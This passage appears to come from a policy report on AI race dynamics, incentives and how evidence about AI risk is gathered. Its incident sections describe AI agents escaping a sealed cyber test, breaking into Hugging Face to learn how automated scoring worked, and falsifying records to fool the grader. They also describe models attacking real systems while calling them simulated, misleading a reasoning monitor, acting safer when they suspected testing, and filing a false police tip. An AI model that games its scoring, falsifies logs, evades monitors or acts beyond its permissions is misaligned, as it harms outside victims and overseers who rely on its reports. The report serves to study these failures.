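| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Trust is the Stag Hunt, and Preemption includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Subversion, the leader expects to win often enough without cutting corners, while the laggard sees a risky sprint as its best chance. Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier because a sprint is less likely to decide the race. When Roussel and colleagues double the role of this uncertainty, equal rivals enter Trust at a cost of about 0.8 and Safe Harmony at about 2.2.

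Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs for future work, but their formulas show what would happen. If one of two equal rivals rates the harm from losing control at 10 and the other rates it at 1, the worried state pauses whatever its rival does, and the unworried state races. This reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the paused state would win less than a fifth of the time.

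*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that pausing alone is much weaker than pausing together. In its baseline case, a leader can pause for 12 months before its follower overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 29% even if the leader picks the best moment to pause. With a mutual pause of 24 months, the chance is 6.7%.

### When each side thinks the race is unavoidable

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, namely that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether rivals race. In his basic model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and that state wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything,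 the expected results are:

- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the state that deploys first
- −(1 − π)*D* for the state that follows.

The expected catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state prefers to go first whenever *V* is more than *I*/π, but deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because a state there will deploy even though it expects to lose.

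Suppose *I* is 9, *D* is 900 and the AI has a 90% chance of being safe. Each state will deploy for any prize above 10, although deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 110. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 210 but leaves the first at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

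The loss from disaster cancels out in the philosopher's model too, once a side assumes that its rival will build. The two models differ in whether the rival might hold back. Tan starts with the race already under way and lets each state choose only between leading and following, which rules out the outcome in which neither deploys. Learning that the danger is greater will not make a government that sees its position this way slow down, but good evidence that its rival would stop might. Tan also predicts that "warning shots", accidents short of total disaster, will fail to slow the race. That seems right only if an accident leaves each side just as sure that the other will carry on.

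The cancellation also requires both states to be equally safe. A state that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With *D* at 900, a safety advantage of one percentage point is worth 9, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. So the people who fear AI most can have the strongest motive to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as leaders who have justified racing in this way. By the same arithmetic, a state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to hold back.

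### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, so a firm can slow down without stopping. The model has four parts.

1. Each of two firms develops its AI at a speed between 0 and 1.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. It stands for progress in safety research and in society's preparations.
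3. Nothing can go wrong while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard either stays constant or grows as the leader pulls further ahead of safety.
4. A firm's profit grows at rate α when the firm itself develops at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if both advance together.

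Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, advancing at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would leave the value of racing unchanged. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, a constant risk of losing everything cancels an equal rate of growth. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth from racing.

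In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half, the discount rate is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a firm's profit rises by 20% a year from its own full-speed progress and falls by 10% a year from its rival's, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and the effective hazard is 9% a year.

If both firms pace, profits grow by 5% a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of its current profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but each firm is worth only 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.45 years of profit. Both firms therefore prefer the outcome where both pace. But if its rival never slows down, a firm with a small lead that slows down until the rival catches up is worth about 3.40 years of profit instead of 3.45, a small loss but enough to keep it racing.

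With these growth rates, there are three regions. They describe strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions.

- Below an effective hazard of 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between 5% and 10%, both are equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This upper limit is (1 − *g*)α, the growth that a firm gives up by pacing alone.

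When the hazard from racing is below 5% a year, the firms have no failure to solve among themselves. At a constant 3%, racing is worth about 4.35 years of profit to each firm and pacing only 4, so both would turn down a binding agreement to pace. If 3% is the true figure, better information won't change their decision either. But ten years of racing would carry a 26% chance of disaster, and the firms count only their own lost profits. If a disaster would also harm the public, someone else has to make the firms take that harm into account.

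If the firms believe the hazard is 3% when it is really 9%, they have a learning failure. Correcting that belief would make pacing possible, but racing would remain stable too, so the firms would still need assurance. If the true hazard is 12%, correcting the belief is enough to rule out all-out racing as an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress also helps. At a constant hazard of 3%, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two limits to 2% and 4%, which makes pacing possible, because firms can grow faster without risk and gain less by racing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, safety research could backfire by making a dangerous technology tempting enough to use. Starting early also matters. If safety is already far behind the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader races forever because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

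All this assumes each firm can see how advanced the other is. But developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. Rivals learn about the model only when it is deployed. A firm can then race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it has built by the time its rival responds. Below the lower limit, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper limit, it can survive any delay. Between the two limits, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

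How short the delay must be depends heavily on the danger. With the growth rates above and a constant hazard of 9% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of about six years. At 6% a year, it allows only about ten and a half months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, could shorten the delay by reporting on progress before deployment.

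### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers in such tables beyond how they rank the outcomes. That ranking is enough to tell a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt, but calculating a threshold of 10% also requires a ratio between the value of winning and the harm from a catastrophe. Reasonable people could defend ratios that put the threshold anywhere from below 1% to 50%. So the models are better at showing which way a change in beliefs shifts incentives than at showing whether today's governments have crossed a threshold.

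States are also divided internally. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party in the United States competes with domestic opponents as well as foreign rivals, with a presidential election every four years, and that this can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. Elections also make it harder to reassure a rival, which may trust the current president's view of the risk but still has to guess the next president's.

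Even if everyone knows they are in a Stag Hunt, they can end up in the bad equilibrium. Conitzer compares the situation to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, a single candle will burn it down. A tenant who lived there alone would never light one, but a tenant who expects the other to light candles anyway gains nothing by going without.

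Conitzer thinks people would end up there mainly through habit. For years the tenants have burned tiny candles without harm, and when the shops start selling only large ones, each still expects the other to light them. AI developers may be in a similar position. Each has watched the others push ahead for years while the stakes were lower, and may keep expecting them to after the danger has grown enough to make a joint pause stable.

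## How evidence about AI risk is produced, shared and believed

A government that puts the risk from advanced AI at 15% can face different strategic incentives from one that puts it at 1%, so the source of these estimates matters a great deal. Before evidence changes a policy, someone has to observe something, disclose it, and work out what it means, and then decision-makers have to believe it and turn it into a rule. Learning can fail at any of these five steps.

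The incidents of July to October 2026 are unusually well documented because two developers published dated accounts of what their own models did. In the most serious incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step, and OpenAI had tried to seal them off from the internet. Some reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

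### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

Signs of trouble appeared two months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began using an internal software service as a message board in May, which nobody had planned. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. The overloaded service failed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down, made some repairs, and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July.

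People at OpenAI had therefore seen the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. A binding agreement with its rivals would not obviously have changed this, because the evidence already existed within OpenAI but had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

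Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, but did not identify whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event only after a new alert on 19 July and a comparison of stolen login details on 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists OpenAI's week of ignorance among the main findings and warns that the next target could be a bank or a hospital.

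### Why a record without disasters proves little

Before July 2026, there was no known case of a group of AI agents attacking a company without authorisation, but this was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

Suppose *n* independent trials each carry the same unknown chance *p* of a disaster, and no disaster has happened. The probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 100 model releases without a disaster, the risk per release could still be 3%. Developers would need about 30,000 releases without a disaster to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

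The approximation is inaccurate when there are very few trials. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If each year counts as one trial, the exact calculation shows that four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 53%.

The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If observers catch only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound after a clean record rises to 3/(*dn*), so it is ten times higher when they catch one in ten. Anthropic ran into this problem in July, when it searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs after the Hugging Face news. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had broken into the real systems of three organisations, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. A week earlier, when the company knew of no such cases, the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper limit at 1 in 47,000,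 half the rate the search found.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The original six runs weren't independent, since four of them involved attacks on the same organisation during the same exercise.

Models also change between trials. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October. A clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor, and that evidence weakens as progress speeds up.

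A model may also behave differently when it appears to be being tested. Upstox reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being evaluated and generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected that it was. Anthropic did not think this had prevented the company from finding important problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that such behaviour has become more common and has made pre-release testing less reliable.

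A model can also treat a real environment as a simulated one. In the July incidents, the Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing the internet as simulated while it did real damage. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

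Experience is good evidence about harms that are common and easy to see, but not about rare ones. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity can't learn from a failure it never recovers from. People have to learn about such risks from near misses, which they can do only if someone reports them.

### Who pays for evidence and who publishes it

The table shows how long the 2026 incidents took to come to light.

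| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Victims heard from developer | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

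The longest delays came before discovery. Once Anthropic started looking for the first three intrusions, it took a day to find them and three more to begin telling the victims. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed them. In the police case, a small Claude model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip through a form about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms. The police system had treated the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

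OpenAI's announcement also led to evidence elsewhere. Anthropic says the announcement prompted its own review, which began two days later and found intrusions that had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic then urged other developers to search their own records. A non-profit group sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI's disclosure was not purely generous, but it mostly benefited others while OpenAI bore most of the drawbacks.

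Evidence about risk is a public good in the sense that everyone can learn from it, whoever produces it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) and *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) present economic models of this situation, in which players choose repeatedly between a safe option and an uncertain one. Everyone sees the results, so each player would prefer that someone else experiment.

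A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much learning this can prevent. Two firms consider researching a way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models.

1. The research costs $10 million a month. If the idea is sound, each month brings a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth $300 million to each firm. If it is unsound, nothing ever comes of it.
2. Both firms start out 80% sure that the idea is sound, and they lose confidence with every month that brings no result.
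3. A firm that counts only its own gain continues while its confidence is above two in three, because 0.05 × $300 million × 2/3 is $10 million. It gives up after 14 months.
4. Counting both firms' gains, the research is worth continuing until confidence falls to one in three, which takes 41 months.

A sound idea has a 49% chance of still being undiscovered after 14 months and a 12% chance after 41. Adding a second firm doesn't help if each acts alone. In the main equilibria that Keller and colleagues study, the firms together give up at the same level of confidence as a single firm would, and they may take longer to reach it because each hopes the other will do the experimenting. Bolton and Harris find a small opposing effect, in which a firm may experiment more today because good results would encourage others to join in later.

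Firms can have even less incentive to fund safety research than the model suggests, because the results may hurt the firm that pays for them. A test that finds a danger can delay that firm's product and reduce its sales, while rivals can read the finding without losing any sales themselves.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its findings on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions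 about risk.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

The result of the agreement test depends on the reason. If Anthropic fears only that it would lose ground by publishing alone, a binding agreement under which all developers publish could remove much of the problem, so what looks like a learning failure is partly a coordination failure. An agreement to publish would not help with the roadmap, because the roadmap would still speed up everyone who read it. Disclosure to a small group of inspectors might help with both, though the public would have to trust the inspectors.

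### How first explanations changed

Disclosed evidence still needs interpreting, and the developers' first interpretations in 2026 were soon superseded. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a test. It then invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out, within hours, how to produce the answers. They spent most of their effort making the answers look legitimate, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

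This explanation is more worrying than stolen answers because the agents had put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, which investigators use to find out what happened. More than 7% of the transcripts in METR's data contained false entries. The false entries that investigators saw were small experiments and easy to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring system.

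Anthropic reversed its reading of its three incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a fault in how the model behaves). The company largely accepted its models' statements that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

By 9 September, after six weeks of further work, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The newest model had stopped its attack in the original run but continued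 it in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

The change of diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. The remedy for an operational failure is a better barrier between the test and the internet. Misalignment also requires changes in training, and it could appear where there is no barrier. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about that comparison because the newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

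Outside investigators also face constraints. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove any information that was not public. The investigation did not cover the warning signs in May or OpenAI's own response. METR took no payment, and it said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what its report noted.

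METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to a METR investigation of its own incidents, lasting eight weeks unless the two extend it. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. METR wants such inquiries to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent study.

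### Experts who do not converge

Good evidence changes policy only if policymakers believe it, and they often turn to experts whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 100.

The clearest demonstration that people can debate AI risk at length without converging dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for the source of their disagreement. Those worried about AI risk were specialists in the field, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group moved much towards the other after weeks of reading and argument. The worried group's final median estimate of the probability of an existential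 catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer was likely to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. The groups gave much closer probabilities, 40% and 30%, that AI would have a terrible effect on humanity within a thousand years, so a large part of their dispute was about timing.

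Two governments that disagreed as much as these groups would probably be on opposite sides of the 10% threshold in the previous section's example. The risk in that example was the chance that the winner loses control, which is not quite what the forecasters estimated. The forecasters also expected most of their disagreement to remain after years of new evidence.

Larger surveys find a similar spread. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

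*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large expert panel, which covers more kinds of harm. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 risks in which they had expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

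If governments and companies carried on as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. With practical, cost-effective precautions, those two estimates fell to about 12% and 7%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These averages are hard to interpret because an expert could have had in mind either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far more likely. The panelists all study AI risks, and some had volunteered. Such specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though their definitions of catastrophe mostly required far more deaths. The number of experts per risk also ranged from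 34 to 163.

The panel's median estimates clustered around moderate harm, but the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without a history, such as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues distinguish this disagreement from disputes about who should be responsible for each risk, which are largely about values. More data won't settle who ought to pay for preventing a danger, though it might settle who is exposed to it.

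The same report can also change some readers' forecasts much more than others'. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that many people had revised their forecasts after METR's November findings on the speed of Anthropic's research, but that he had made only minor changes because he already expected something similar. METR's own team had not expected such a large acceleration. An outsider has trouble telling whether an expert whose views barely change is well informed or stubborn. Governments have the same trouble judging each other's warnings, and rivals have extra reasons for distrust.

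### Acting before the evidence is in

When experts disagree this much, governments have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI is advancing quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

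Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should base AI policy on a scientific understanding of the risks, and that this understanding was still too limited. They wanted more research into how much AI adds to existing dangers, more openness from developers, and better ways to detect harm early. Their argument is strongest when a rule is costly and hard to repeal. A rule based on a bad guess can waste money, fail to prevent the harm, and make people less willing to accept the next one.

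Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but think that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because some harms are harder to measure than others and the companies that a rule would restrain hold much of the data. They compare demands for such proof to campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that a government's first rules should make it easier to find and study the risks.

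The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to help produce evidence, and their 2025 article in *Science* proposes policies for doing so, such as legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime about a danger that is plausible but unproven. The 2026 incidents give Casper and colleagues some support, since most of the crucial records were inside the companies, and a regulator who had insisted on public evidence in June would have found very little. But the incidents don't show that a rule written in June would have been good, since even Anthropic, with full access to its own records, misread them in July.

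Developers also have to decide whether to act before a model has been shown to be dangerous. Anthropic kept its restrictions on biological questions fairly light while it could give assurances about what its earlier models could do. For its current models, the company says that "the evidence is no longer certain", and WDBO reports that it has tightened the restrictions. It did so because it could no longer show that the models were safe, even though it had not shown that they were dangerous.

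Economists have studied how fast to adopt a technology while people are still learning about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as good news accumulates. If the damage grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that don't pay for all of the damage adopt too fast. Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the best pace depends on how people learn about the harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, using it sooner reveals the harms sooner, which can favor faster adoption, especially if society can reverse course.

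An example, again with invented numbers, shows why both can be right. Full use of a technology brings benefits of 10 a year. There is a 20% chance that it also does damage of 60 a year, so the first year of full use is worth −2 on average. After that year, people learn whether the technology does this damage. They stop using it if it does, and otherwise get another ten years of benefits.

- If laboratory research will reveal the truth anyway, waiting is best. It is worth 80, an 80% chance of ten good years.
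- If only use can reveal the truth, waiting is worth nothing. A trial at a tenth of full scale costs 0.2 on average and is worth 79.8 overall, while a full launch is worth 78.
- If even a small trial could set off the full damage, and nobody could stop it for the whole eleven years, the expected damage would be 132. The trial would then be worth −51.

Learning by use therefore favors a limited trial over a quick full launch, unless the full launch would teach people much more, or much sooner. The Hugging Face case fits Gans's account fairly well, because people learned a great deal from running the agents and the companies could repair the damage. It also shows how a trial can spread beyond its limits, since OpenAI thought it was running a sealed test but some of the damage fell on an outside company. The last line of the example would apply to an AI that nobody could shut down.

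### From an incident to a rule

Companies changed their own rules within weeks. OpenAI blocked the test that the agents had been taking, rebuilt parts of its systems and increased its monitoring of how agents reason. Anthropic added tests based on its incidents and set requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's changes also followed a second set of failures. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

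However, new monitors can repeat old mistakes. Anthropic checked whether one of its new tools that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the earlier incidents. The tool missed the worst one because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Lawmakers also moved quickly, but the evidence they cited for their first bill was an incident that its reporting duty would not have covered. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the problem. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on a government order. They would also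 have to report certain serious events, but only those that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke in, so the break-in would have been exempt.

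## When better information helps cooperation and when it harms it

Accurate information can make rivals more careful or less careful, depending partly on whether they learn about each other or about a danger they share. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams could take more risk once they learned how capable they all were. In the philosopher's model of superintelligence, two sides could agree on a pause once they learned that the danger was high. The effect also depends on when people learn a fact and whether they hear it from someone who wants them to slow down.

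### Knowing where the danger begins

The best experimental evidence comes from research on climate negotiations. Countries may avoid a climate catastrophe if their combined emissions stay below some tipping point, but nobody knows exactly where that point is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, turned this problem into a game for groups of ten. They used it again in a 2014 follow-up, with these payoffs:

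1. Each player has €11 to spend on chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. A player can buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each.
2. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it.
3. If the group buys fewer chips than a threshold, every player loses €15. A separate €20, which players can't spend on chips, covers the loss.
4. Before buying, players propose a target for the group and pledge an amount of their own. Nothing holds them to either.

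Without the threshold, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to the buyer.

When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt. If each player buys 15 chips, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids the loss. A player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 but brings the catastrophe on everyone, including themselves, so nobody gains by buying fewer as long as the others buy 15. It is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, because one player can't reach 150 alone.

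If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, this deterrent disappears. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, a player who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets €0.20 back, while the group gets €2. No player therefore gains by buying expensive chips, even though everyone would like the group to buy enough chips.

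By the same arithmetic, if the range of uncertainty is *R* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer when 15/*R* + 0.05 is at least 1. So the uncertainty is too great once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss should not remove the incentive to cooperate. If missing a known threshold cost each player either €10 or €20 with equal odds, a cheat would still expect to lose €15. In the 2012 experiment, described in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, cooperation survived uncertainty about the damage but collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain, as predicted. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the 2012 and 2014 experiments at 85% when players knew the threshold and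 about zero when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

In the follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested five ranges on 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
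| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of full safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. Outcomes therefore worsened sharply between widths of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The last column shows that uncertainty also made people's promises less reliable. A government that sees its rivals fall short of their pledges may conclude that they are dishonest, when part of the cause is that nobody knows where the danger begins.

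### Warnings that arrive partway through

In the 2014 experiment, players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was, but a real warning would come after years of vagueness, when habits have formed. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore let 240 people, in groups of six, contribute over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

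Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided catastrophe 90% of the time. Groups told only that it was between $0 and $240 had an average chance of 42% of avoiding it. Other groups started with the same wide range but received an unexpected warning halfway through. Their chance was 38% when the warning narrowed the range to $84–$156, and 61% when it narrowed the range to $108–$132.

The precise warning clearly raised contributions, to an average of $124 compared with $101 for groups that got no warning. But there were only ten groups in each condition, and the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant. Groups with this warning could have removed all risk by contributing $132, or just $22 each, yet only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster.

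Uncertainty did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, partly because the range started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk. In their 100-to-200 game, the first 100 chips had no effect on the risk.

A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. The same three researchers tested this with 750 people in groups of five in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026). The groups first heard that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They then contributed much more than groups that got no warning, which made them more likely to pass the old midpoint of 100. But the difference between their contributions and those of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start was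 not statistically significant, and the warning may not have been enough to get them past the new threshold.

Part of the reason is how late it was. A group could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had paid 60 by the halfway point needed to pay 90 of those 100 to reach 150.
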